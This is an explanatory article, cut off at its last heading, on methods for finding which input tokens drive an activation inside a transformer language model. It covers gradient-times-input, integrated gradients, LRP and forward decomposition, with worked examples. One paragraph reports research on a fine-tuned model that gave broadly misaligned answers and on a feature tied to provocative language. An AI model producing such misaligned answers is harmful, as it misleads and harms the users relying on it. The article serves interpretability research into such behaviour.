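# Finding which input tokens drive an activation inside a language model

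## Activating tokens and the tokens that cause them

Input attribution methods find which parts of a text are responsible for something a neural network computes from it. They give each token (a word or piece of a word) a score for its share in the result. Usually the result is the model's output, and courses such as Bau Lab's *Week 7* teach input attribution as a way to find which tokens led the model to its next word. But the same methods work on activations, the numbers a model computes internally before it produces any output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks through their internal parts, have found activations that rise when a text mentions coffee, a weekday, or something it has mentioned before. They then want to know which words caused the rise in a particular text, and these are often not the words at which it occurred.

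### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token in a table. This vector is the token's embedding. The model then keeps one vector per token position, which each layer changes only by adding to it. This running sum is commonly called the residual stream (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

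Each layer adds to the stream twice. The attention block goes first, and it is the only part of the model that moves information from one position to another. It consists of several heads. At position $i$, a head adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, the fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ selects what the head copies, and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive numbers that sum to one. The head computes the weights afresh for every text, by comparing the vector at position $i$ with the vectors at the positions up to $i$. So an earlier token can matter through the content that a head copies from it, or through its effect on the weights.

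The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) comes next and processes each position separately. It often has thousands of neurons. In its simplest form, each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream $x_i$ and its input weights $w_u$, then applies a nonlinear function $g$ to get its activation, $n_u = g(x_i \cdot w_u)$. The neuron then adds its output vector, scaled by that activation, to the residual stream.

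Before each block, the model also normalizes the vector. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, only divides by their root mean square. Both divisors depend on all the entries, so one token's contribution shrinks when other tokens make the vector larger.

```
               coffee         from          Africa
                  |             |             |
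embedding         +             +             +
                  |             |             |
attention         +------------>+------------>+    adds material from earlier positions
                  |             |             |
MLP neurons       +             +             +    add at one position only
                  |             |             |
                 ...           ...           ...   the same two steps in every further layer
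```

The vertical lines are the residual stream. In the attention row, information moves only rightwards, and each position receives it from every position to its left. A word after "Africa" therefore cannot affect an activation at "Africa", and any information about "coffee" that a neuron there responds to has come through attention.

### Choosing a number to explain

An attribution method needs a single number to explain, the target. How to get one depends on what is active.

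| What is active | Target at position $t$ |
|---|---|
| A neuron | its value, with its sign |
| A direction $d$ in the residual stream | the dot product $x_t \cdot d$ |
| A feature of a learned dictionary | its value, $\mathrm{ReLU}(m \cdot x_t + b)$ |
| A subspace of several dimensions | the cosine similarity between $Px_t$ and $Pq$, where $P$ projects into the subspace and $q$ is a reference vector |

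A neuron's activation is already a single number, but in current models an explanation that pools its positive and negative values would mix two different things. In these models' gated MLPs, each neuron multiplies two projections of the residual stream, $\sigma(w_{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_{up} \cdot x)$, and the product can be strongly negative. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that a strongly active neuron responds to roughly one direction, $w_{up} + w_{gate}$, when its value is positive, and to a nearly perpendicular one, $w_{up} - w_{gate}$, when it is negative. The paper therefore counts every neuron as two features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) likewise gives each neuron a separate description for each sign.

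Researchers have long complained that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide many directions in the residual stream, and these need not line up with any neuron. An SAE is a small separate network trained to rebuild the model's activation vector from a few entries of a much longer list, where each entry is one feature. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the list as $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

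*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder feature as a pair of directions. The encoder direction determines whether the feature fires, and the decoder direction is what it adds to the stream when it does. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) project activations onto the decoder direction and leave out the encoder for simplicity. This is reasonable because they study what features do to the output. The encoder's value is the better attribution target when the question is what switched a feature on.

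A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an SAE shows what the model represents at a given point, while a transcoder shows how a module transforms that representation.

Researchers disagree about how much these learned features differ from plain neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 public transcoders with the models underneath and found many features whose encoder and decoder both match a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these features accounted for 57.9% of all feature activations at 1 billion parameters and 82.8% at 27 billion. The transcoders kept one clear advantage on two-word phrases, which are the smallest case in which an activation has to depend on a neighbouring token. In one test, the selected transcoder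 feature fired on the phrase in its top example for 75.6% of the phrases, while the selected neuron did so for almost none.

Some properties cannot be represented by position along a single line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature of $d$ dimensions as a function from some set of inputs to vectors with $d$ entries. Roughly, they call it irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Their best-known example is a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B on which the days of the week lie in calendar order. A workable measure here is how close the activation comes to one particular vector, the query activation. Measuring how active the circle is would not separate Monday from Thursday, since both lie on it.

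In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) split GPT-2 Small's activation space into perpendicular subspaces. They project two activations into one subspace and usually count them as alike if their cosine similarity there is above 0.85. The preimage of a query activation, an idea from *InversionView* (2024), is the set of all inputs whose activations count as like it.

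Cosine similarity ignores length, though. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, working mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, found that when a prompt left the weekday uncertain, the activation varied mostly along the spoke from the centre of the ring through a day, and less between the days. A cosine measured from that centre would miss most of this variation. They also found that the later layers barely respond to a step around the ring near a weekday, but respond sharply to an equal step between two weekdays. A given rise in similarity may therefore affect the rest of the model a lot or hardly at all, depending on where it starts.

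### Activating tokens and driving tokens

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the text "coffee from Africa" and recorded an SAE feature described as "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance". The feature fired on "Africa" in this text but not in "zebras from Africa". Here "Africa" is the activating token, the one at whose position the feature is active, and "coffee" is a driving token, one whose presence in the context causes the activation. Someone who saw only that the feature fired on "Africa" would classify it as a geography feature.

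The swap shows that the activation depends on "coffee". It doesn't show how much "Africa" contributes, or whether any other place name (or any other noun) would have worked as well. Answering these questions requires a score for each token.

Ronge and colleagues also tested a feature described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It doesn't fire on the word "coffee" alone. It fires mainly on tokens that follow "cup of" or "drank", and it also fires on "cup of poison", so the driving tokens are the words before the drink and the label is wrong about the drink itself. Another feature, "mentions of coffee and related terms", fires on "coffee" even at the end of a string of nonsense, so its activating token and driving token are the same. The researchers tried only a few words of context in each case, so their examples show that the driving tokens can differ from the activating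 token, but not how far apart they can be.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) give some indication in *Circuit Insights* of how often a token by itself is enough to activate a feature. They used the weights of transcoders to predict which tokens should activate each feature, then ran the model to check. This gave a confirmed token description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The remainder is only a rough guide to how many features depend on context, because the method can also miss the right token. Still, in layer 12 of Gemma, where the method did worst, they describe most features as extremely dependent on context.

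### Reading a feature from its top excerpts

The standard way of finding what a feature responds to takes little account of this. Researchers run the model over a large collection of texts and record the feature's activation at every token. They keep the excerpts with the highest values, mark the tokens where the feature fires, and ask a person or another language model what the excerpts have in common. EleutherAI, a research group that published an open-source version in 2024, puts the firing tokens between double angle brackets, as in "he was <<over the moon>> to find".

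Many findings depend on this procedure. For example, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoder features are about as interpretable as SAE features. Part of its evidence is a blind test of 50 features of each kind, in which the experimenters looked at each feature's top excerpts and noted whether they could see a pattern.

The excerpts are often very short. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the explaining model gets the ten tokens with the highest activation and five tokens of context on either side of each, plus fifteen tokens where the feature doesn't activate. It is instructed to "focus on the special words". *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) includes up to 18 tokens on either side of the peak and marks every stretch where the activation reaches 60% of the excerpt's maximum. Windows this short can leave out the token that drives the activation.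 In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a "locality bias" here and report that in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

Highlighting shows the size of the activation at each token, but by then attention has already mixed in information from earlier tokens. The highlighting doesn't show which of those earlier tokens the activation depends on, and a wider window would not fix this. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) treats the token with the highest activation as a "pivot" and searches separately for the context tokens that the activation needs.

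Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature whose pattern was not clear from highlighting the activating tokens alone. The feature, in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, fired on people and things with no evident common theme. They then worked out which earlier tokens contributed most through the attention heads, and hid the rest. This showed that the text had either mentioned each entity explicitly or marked it with a word such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter". They remark that without this step, models that write feature descriptions often produce ones like "variety of words on variety of topics".

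The choice of excerpts is a separate problem. EleutherAI found that explanations based only on the top excerpts were too narrow, and that explanations based on a sample across all activating excerpts scored better. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a similar effect for neurons, which look about as coherent as transcoder features at their highest activations but clearly less coherent over the whole range. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the word "the" dominated the 45 stored examples for one SAE feature, and none of the examples contained any of the 22 tokens that an initial scan of the full vocabulary had found to activate it. Attribution cannot identify these missing tokens because it can only score tokens that are in the text.

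### Causes and effects of an activation

Finding which tokens caused an activation is easy to confuse with finding which activations caused an output, partly because researchers call both "attribution". Arora and colleagues keep them separate by computing two profiles for every neuron. The input attribution has one score for each input token, and the output contribution has one score for each candidate next token.

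Dupre la Tour and Mossing study only how features affect outputs. They took a model that misbehaved more broadly after training on inaccurate health information, collected 35 pairs of good and bad completions of the same prompts, and estimated how much each SAE feature had pushed the model toward the bad completion. The top feature was related to provocative language. Artificially strengthening it in a separate, well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53%. This is good evidence about what the feature does, but the scores don't show which words in a prompt activate it, because they were calculated for features and not for the raw input.

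The tokens a feature fires on can look unrelated to the tokens it makes more likely. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on "on" and certain verbs but mainly produces phrases such as "the basis of". EleutherAI's explaining model could not explain a feature that fired on function words and punctuation until it was also given the tokens the feature makes more likely ("her", "she", "herself").

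## Scores from derivatives

Differentiating the target activation with respect to the token embeddings scores every token at once with the least computation. A transformer computes its activations from the embeddings by operations that have derivatives almost everywhere, so the software that trains these models can compute all the derivatives in one backward pass from the target to the embeddings. But a derivative describes only the effect of small changes, and an analyst usually wants to know what a whole token contributed. Most work on derivative-based scores has tried to estimate that contribution more accurately.

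### Gradient times input

Let $f$ be the target, for example a neuron's value at position $t$, and let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, a vector with $d$ entries. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} f$ lists the derivatives of $f$ with respect to those entries. If each embedding changes by a small amount $\delta_i$, the target changes by roughly $\sum_i \delta_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f$. Erasing token $i$ means setting $\delta_i = -e_i$. That is not a small change, but if the approximation held that far, the target would fall by

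$$s_i = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f = \sum_{k=1}^{d} e_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{i,k}}$$

A token's gradient-times-input score is the dot product of its embedding and the gradient of the target with respect to that embedding. The dot product sums over the $d$ embedding dimensions to give one score, which is positive if the token raises the target and negative if it lowers it. Some analysts use the length of the gradient vector instead. Ferrando and colleagues describe that length as a measure of sensitivity and the dot product as an estimate of importance. The length responds to changes of the embedding in any direction, including many that correspond to no actual word, while the dot product covers only the change from the token's embedding to zero.

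*ADAG* (Arora et al.) uses this formula with a modified gradient to score tokens for individual MLP neurons. The backward pass starts at the neuron's layer and position $t$, so later layers don't affect the scores. Tokens after $t$ cannot affect the neuron, so they score exactly zero.

The formula fails on some very simple functions. Take a unit that computes $f = \min(1, a + b)$, where two tokens supply the numbers $a$ and $b$, and let both be 1. The sum is 2, so the unit sits at its ceiling, and a small change in either token has no effect on it. Both derivatives are 0, and so are both scores, even though the unit's value of 1 comes entirely from these two tokens. (Removing one token at a time also gives 0 and 0 here, since the other is enough to keep the unit at 1.)

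This problem is known as saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which equals $\min(1, x)$. The paper argues that an input should get a nonzero score if changing it alone changes the result, and plain gradients violate this. The MLP neurons of current language models have no such upper limit, but attention weights cannot exceed one.

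### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to average the gradient along the whole way from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline $e'$ is a reference input that stands for the absence of the tokens. All the embeddings move from it in a straight line and at the same time, and each token scores

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i - e_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} f\big(e' + \alpha\,(e - e')\big)\, d\alpha$$

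Along this line, the target changes at the rate $\sum_i (e_i - e_i') \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f$. Integrating the rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the total change, so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(e) - f(e')$$

This property is called completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that it is appealing because each score is a portion of the change in the function, and together the scores account for the whole change.

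In the example, let the baseline be $a = b = 0$. The line from the baseline to the input passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the unit's value is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to either token is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. Each token therefore scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the unit's rise from 0 to 1.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points. With ten steps, the points are $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$. Four lie before the kink and five after it. The point $\alpha = 0.5$ lies exactly on the kink, where the function has no derivative, so the software substitutes a value. If that value is 0, each token scores 0.4 and the total is 0.8. If it is 1, each token scores 0.5 and the total is correct. With 300 steps and a value of 0, each token scores 149/300, or about 0.497.

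Completeness makes such errors easy to detect. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in the function, and adding steps if the two differ. They usually needed between 20 and 300 steps to bring the two within 5% of each other, but 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, but not how it is divided among the inputs. In the example, $a$ gets all the credit if it rises to 1 before $b$ starts to move, and $b$ gets all the credit if it moves first, yet both divisions satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Shapley values, which average over all the orders in which the tokens could arrive, also score such inputs equally, and they give the same answer as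 the straight line here.

Integrated gradients and averaging over orders give different scores for $\min(a, b)$, a unit that activates only when both tokens are present. With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, integrated gradients gives $a$ the whole score of 1, because $a$ is the smaller number all along the line. Averaging over orders gives each token one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". The choice matters a good deal when looking for driving tokens, because integrated gradients can give a score of zero to a word that the feature requires.

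The baseline matters as much as the path. If the example starts from $a = b = 0.5$, the unit is already at 1, so there is no change to distribute and both tokens score 0. Those scores are correct, but only as an explanation of the change from that baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use embeddings of all zeros. No real token has such an embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, which makes zero the natural limiting case of an unimportant word. Bau Lab lists padding tokens, the average embedding and random text as alternatives, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. When the target is inside the model, such as a neuron, it can have a sizeable value on the baseline. The scores then explain only the difference between that value and its value on the actual input.

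### From outputs to internal units

Sundararajan and colleagues set out to explain a network's predictions. Replacing the prediction with a neuron's activation changes nothing in their derivation, but the first extensions to internal units asked how much of a prediction passes through a given neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, review this work. It began in 2018 with conductance, a measure by Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan. If $y$ is the neuron's activation and $F$ the output, the conductance of $y$ is

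$$\sum_i (e_i - e_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\, \nabla_{e_i} y \; d\alpha \;=\; \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Computing the left side requires the neuron's derivative with respect to every input. The right side, which Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje worked out in the same year, requires only the change in $y$ at each step and takes much less compute. The left side is still more useful for finding driving tokens. If the network ends at the neuron, so that $F = y$, the factor $\partial F / \partial y$ is 1 and each term of the sum on the left is a token's integrated-gradients score for that neuron.

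Later researchers introduced shortcuts that are not quite equivalent to conductance. One, which Arora and colleagues call IG-inputs, averages $\partial F/\partial y$ over the path and multiplies by the total change in $y$. Suppose $y = \min(1, a+b)$ as before, and $F = y^2$. The output rises from 0 to 1, and conductance correctly assigns 1 to the neuron. IG-inputs assigns 1.5, because it also counts the gradient over the second half of the path, where $y$ no longer changes. Another variant moves $y$ itself evenly from its baseline value to its actual value, and also assigns 1.

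### The modified backward pass

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs many because it samples the slope along a path. LRP began in 2015 as a way to score how much an image classifier relies on each pixel. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers and defined it between any two neurons, but traced relevance back only to the attention heads, not to the input tokens.

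LRP starts with the target's value and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. Suppose a unit with value $f_j$ has received relevance $R_j$. In the form that Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive, an input $x_i$ to that unit receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = x_i \, J_{ji} \, \frac{R_j}{f_j}$$

where $J_{ji}$ is the slope of $f_j$ with respect to $x_i$. The total relevance of $x_i$ is the sum over all the units it feeds. The aim is conservation: every layer should hold the same total, so that the token scores add up to the target. This corresponds to completeness with a baseline where the target is zero.

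If $\rho$ is relevance divided by activation, the rule becomes $\rho_i = \sum_j J_{ji}\,\rho_j$. This is the chain rule, so a relevance pass is an ordinary backward pass. With the true slopes, it gives gradient times input. LRP replaces the true slopes with different ones, so *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the scores as the input multiplied by a modified gradient.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) collects a set of substitutions for transformers. The name stands for relevance patching, because the method multiplies $\rho$ by the difference between a component's activations on two prompts. With a zero baseline, the multiplier is the activation itself, or the embedding when we score tokens.

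| Operation | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | $x / r(x)$, after centring in LayerNorm | treats the divisor $r(x)$ as a constant |
| SiLU or GELU | $z \cdot \sigma(z)$ or $z \cdot \Phi(z)$ | treats $\sigma(z)$ or $\Phi(z)$ as a constant |
| Attention | $\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$ | treats the weights $a_{ij}$ as constants |
| Product in a gated MLP | $g \cdot u$ | halves the gradient to each factor |
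| Matrix multiplication | $xW$ | leaves the gradient unchanged, in the simplest version |

The forward pass is unchanged, so the target keeps its true value. For a neuron that fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa", the backward pass goes as follows.

1. It starts at the neuron with a gradient of 1 and passes half of the usual gradient to each of the two factors that the neuron multiplies.
2. It follows the neuron's input weights back to the normalized vector and divides by the stored divisor to reach the residual stream at "Africa".
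3. At each addition in the stream, it sends the same gradient to the earlier stream and to the block that added to it.
4. At each attention head, it sends gradient to "coffee", "from" and "Africa" in proportion to the attention weights, by way of $W_{OV}$. Nothing goes to the queries and keys, the vectors from which the head computed those weights.
5. At the bottom of the model, it takes the dot product of each token's gradient with its embedding.

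Arora and colleagues note in *ADAG* that activation times gradient, summed over all positions and dimensions of the residual stream, equals the target at every layer, so stopping the backward pass early doesn't change the sum. But a position's score belongs to its token only at the embeddings, because by a middle layer the vector at "from" may already contain information about "coffee".

Treating a nonlinear function as a constant multiplier also solves the running example. At $a + b = 2$ the unit's value is 1, so the multiplier is $1/2$ and each token scores 0.5. These scores match integrated gradients because, for any unit $g(z)$ where $z$ is a weighted sum of the inputs without a constant term and $g(0) = 0$, the average slope along the line from zero is $g(z)/z$. For SiLU this ratio is $\sigma(z)$, the quantity in the table. In a deep network the two methods give different scores, because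 the intermediate activations don't move in straight lines when the embeddings do.

A weakness of LRP is that its scores can change when the same function is written differently. If the same unit is written as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$, the ReLU's input is $-1$, so its multiplier is 0, both tokens score 0, and all the relevance goes to the constant 1. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to LRP because they held that attributions should depend only on the function a network computes. The objection is weaker for someone studying one particular model, whose SiLU really is a product of $z$ and $\sigma(z)$. Still, freezing the multiplier is a choice, and other choices would give different scores.

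Even without any rewriting, constant terms can keep the input scores from adding up to the activation. Achtibat and colleagues point out that these terms absorb part of the relevance, which then never reaches the inputs. Llama's attention and MLP blocks have no constant terms, but SAE features do. For example, a feature with the value $\mathrm{ReLU}(m \cdot x + b)$, where $m \cdot x = 5$ and $b = -2$, has an activation of 3, but its input scores add up to 5. The difference comes from $b$ and does not indicate an error in the scores.

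### Products and normalization

A theorem of Euler's explains both the halved gradients and the constant divisors. Suppose that scaling the input by $c$ scales a function by $c^k$, so that $f(cx) = c^k f(x)$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives

$$x \cdot \nabla f(x) = k\, f(x)$$

For a linear function, $k = 1$, and gradient times input adds up to the function's value, as it should. Arora and colleagues apply the theorem to gated MLPs. With $\sigma$ fixed at a constant $s$, a neuron computes $s\,(w_{gate} \cdot x)(w_{up} \cdot x)$. Doubling $x$ quadruples this product, so $k = 2$ and the scores add up to twice the activation. If the gate and up projections are 2 and 3, $s$ is about 0.88 and the activation is about 5.3, but the scores add up to about 10.6. The error doubles with each gated MLP, so without halving, a contribution that passes through ten of them would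 be counted 1,024 times.

Normalization is the case $k = 0$. Doubling a vector also doubles RMSNorm's divisor $r(x)$, which leaves the result unchanged. Euler's theorem then gives

$$x \cdot \nabla\, \mathrm{norm}(x) = 0$$

for every entry of the output. An MLP neuron reads the residual stream only through a normalization. With the true gradient, the scores at its input therefore add up to zero, however active the neuron is. (Real models add a tiny constant $\varepsilon$ inside the square root, which leaves a negligible remainder.)

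Suppose one token contributes $(3, 0)$ to the residual stream and another contributes $(0, 4)$, and the target is the first entry after normalization. The divisor is 3.54, so the target is 0.85. The true gradient gives the first token a score of 0.54 and the second a score of $-0.54$. The negative score reflects a real effect, because the second token makes the vector longer and so shrinks the first entry. But if a single token had contributed the whole vector $(3, 4)$, its relevance would cancel to $0.54 - 0.54 = 0$, even though it was the only contributor to the target. If the divisor is treated as a constant, the first token scores 0.85 and the second scores 0, and a single token that contributed the whole vector also scores 0.85.

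Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call this loss "relevance collapse" and treat the divisor as a constant to prevent it. But the scores then leave out the fact that a larger share of the normalized vector for one token means a smaller share for the others. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so relevance collapse affects targets that use it too.

This property also affects integrated gradients, but near the start of the path. From a baseline of zeros, the scaled vector $\alpha x$ has almost the same normalized value for every $\alpha$ that is not close to zero, so nearly all the change happens at the start. For the vector $(3, 4)$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the first coordinate's normalized value has a total change of 0.85, but a ten-step sum gives less than 0.0001. The completeness check would reveal the error. Real embeddings can have much smaller entries, which spreads the change over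 more of the path, but the example shows why a coarse sum can be badly wrong in a transformer even when no unit has a kink.

### Frozen attention

By the product rule, a small change in the text alters a head's output at position $i$ by

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,(dx_j)\, W_{OV} \;+\; \sum_j (da_{ij})\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The first term is a change in what the head copies, and the second is a change in where it copies from. Freezing attention drops the second term. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues justify this by conservation, because the weights and the vectors they multiply both depend on the input, and differentiating through both would stop the scores from adding up correctly. The scores then show which tokens supplied the information that attention moved, but not which tokens caused attention to move it.

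The difference is largest in the pattern "A B ... A", where a token repeats and the model predicts the token that followed it last time. If "Mara Voss" appears early in a story, a second "Mara" makes "Voss" likely. In the standard account, two attention heads produce this prediction. At the position of "Voss", the first head stores the information that the previous token was "Mara". The other head, called an induction head, operates at the second "Mara". Its query matches the stored information, so it attends to "Voss" and copies it forward.

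Suppose the target measures how strongly the activation at the second "Mara" represents "Voss". The induction head computes a match score for each of the ten positions it can attend to. It then turns the scores into weights with softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. "Voss" has a match score of 4.39 and the other nine positions have 0, so "Voss" gets a weight of 0.9. If copying "Voss" with a weight of 1 would contribute 10 to the target and the other tokens contribute nothing, the target is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

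| Token | Score with frozen attention | Fall in the target after replacing the token |
|---|---|---|
| First "Mara" | 0 | 8 |
| "Voss" | 9 | 9 |
| Second "Mara" | 0 | 8 |

Replacing either "Mara" destroys the match, so the weight on "Voss" drops to 0.1. All three tokens are driving tokens, but only "Voss" gets a score. In a real model the other two would get small scores, because the induction head also copies some of the mark and the residual stream carries the second "Mara" upwards. The falls in the last column add up to 25, so scores that add up to 9 cannot reproduce them. Some distortion is unavoidable when several tokens are each necessary and the scores must be complete.

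If the attention weights are left unfrozen, the true gradient gives both the query at the second "Mara" and the matching key a score of 3.95 in this example. But these scores shrink when attention saturates, which is the same problem the unit $\min(1, a+b)$ had. If a better match raised the attention weight to 0.999, the target would rise to 9.99, while the query's score would fall to 0.09. The closer the weight on "Voss" is to 1, the less a small change in the match affects it, and the less credit the two occurrences of "Mara" receive.

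Achtibat and colleagues nevertheless object to cutting the path. Earlier work had stopped relevance at the softmax and at normalization, which they consider a way around the problem and no solution to it. AttnLRP keeps the softmax in the backward pass and applies the general rule to it. If $z_i$ is a match score and $R_i$ the relevance that has arrived at the weight $a_i$, the match score receives

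$$z_i \Big( R_i - a_i \sum_j R_j \Big)$$

When all the relevance $R$ lies on one weight, as it does for "Voss", this equals $z(1 - a)R$. The match receives 44% of the relevance at a weight of 0.9 and less than 1% at 0.999, and the rest goes to a constant term. The two occurrences of "Mara" now get some credit, but they get the least when the head concentrates its attention most strongly on one token.

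*ADAG* computes its scores with attention frozen. Arora and colleagues mention attribution through queries and keys as an extension they have not yet studied for MLP neurons. A score near zero in their profiles is therefore weak evidence that a token is irrelevant to a feature that responds to repetition. Replacing the token and running the model again is a more direct test.

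## Scores from decomposing the forward pass

Decomposition works forward from the input, whereas derivatives work backwards from the target. It splits the vector at each position into one part per input token, then carries the parts up through the layers. This is possible because the residual stream is a running sum. Each token's score is the projection of its part onto a feature's direction. As long as the parts add up to the whole vector, the scores are complete, meaning that they add up to the vector's projection. Once an analyst freezes the attention weights, most of a transformer's operations act on each part separately. MLP neurons do not, and the methods differ mainly in how they handle them.

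### One attention head

A head's output at position $i$ is a sum over the positions it attends to. If $x_j$ is the normalized vector at position $j$, that position contributes this much along a feature's direction $d$:

$$a_{ij}\,(x_j W_{OV} \cdot d)$$

Golimblevskaia and colleagues use this product to trace a transcoder feature back through individual heads, with the feature's encoder direction as $d$. The factor in brackets, the projected value vector, is what the head would add along $d$ if it attended only to position $j$.

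Suppose a head at "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" has these values:

| Position | Attention weight | Projected value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Africa" | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| "coffee" | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| "from" | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |

The head adds 1.5 in total. "Africa" gets 70% of the attention, but "coffee" contributes more, and "from" lowers the activation even though its attention weight is positive. Attention weights alone would rank the tokens in the wrong order and would not show that the contribution of "from" is negative.

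A single head rarely explains an activation fully, though. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a dictionary of attention features on an 18-layer model in *Progress on Attention* and compared it with a version that tied each feature to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, which suggests that models spread one behaviour over several heads. Beyond the first layer, the contributions also come from positions and still have to be traced back to input tokens.

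### Attention rollout and DecompX

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, was an early attempt to get from positions back to tokens. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $\bar{A}$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the results across layers:

$$R = \prod_\ell \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + I\big)$$

Row $i$ of $R$ gives the token scores for position $i$. The formula contains no value vectors and no target, so the scores are the same whatever one wants to explain. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for the prompt "The capital of France is". Rollout gives 0.35 to the BOS token (the marker at the start of the text) and 0.13 to every other token, whether the target is "Paris" or "known".

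Later methods include parts of the computation that rollout leaves out, as *FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) summarizes. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) took the length of the value vectors into account. GlobEnc (2022) combined such lengths with rollout, and DecompX (2023) carried the vectors themselves through every component, including the MLPs. Lengths have no sign, so by length, "from" in the table above would count as a supporter. *FrugalPrompt* still uses GlobEnc and DecompX, on a small BERT model, to decide which words of a prompt to delete before sending it to a larger model.

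### DePass

DePass, short for decomposed forward pass, applies the same idea to current text-generating models. Let $x_{i,m}$ be the part of the vector at position $i$ that belongs to input token $m$.

1. At the embeddings, each position has one nonzero part, its own: $x_{i,i} = e_i$, and $x_{i,m} = 0$ for every other token.
2. Normalization divides every part by the same number, the root mean square of the whole vector $x_i$, and applies the model's fixed scaling. Call the result $\hat{x}_{i,m}$.
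3. Attention moves every part with the head's actual weights, so that $x_{i,m}$ grows by $\sum_h \sum_j a^h_{ij}\,\hat{x}_{j,m} W^h_{OV}$.
4. Each MLP neuron $k$ adds its output vector $v_k$, scaled by its activation $n_k$. DePass computes the dot product of the neuron's input weights $w_k$ with each part and turns these numbers into shares with softmax:

$$\alpha_{m,k} = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot x_{i,m})}{\sum_{m'} \exp(w_k \cdot x_{i,m'})}$$

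   Token $m$'s part then grows by $\sum_k \alpha_{m,k}\, n_k v_k$.
5. At the chosen layer, token $m$ scores $d \cdot x_{i,m}$.

In "coffee from Africa", the vector at "Africa" starts with a single part, for "Africa" itself. The first attention block adds parts for "coffee" and "from", and the first MLP divides its neurons' outputs among all three. One pass yields scores for every position, layer and direction, whereas a backward pass covers one target. The decomposition needs more memory because each vector is split into one vector per token.

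### How to share out a neuron's output

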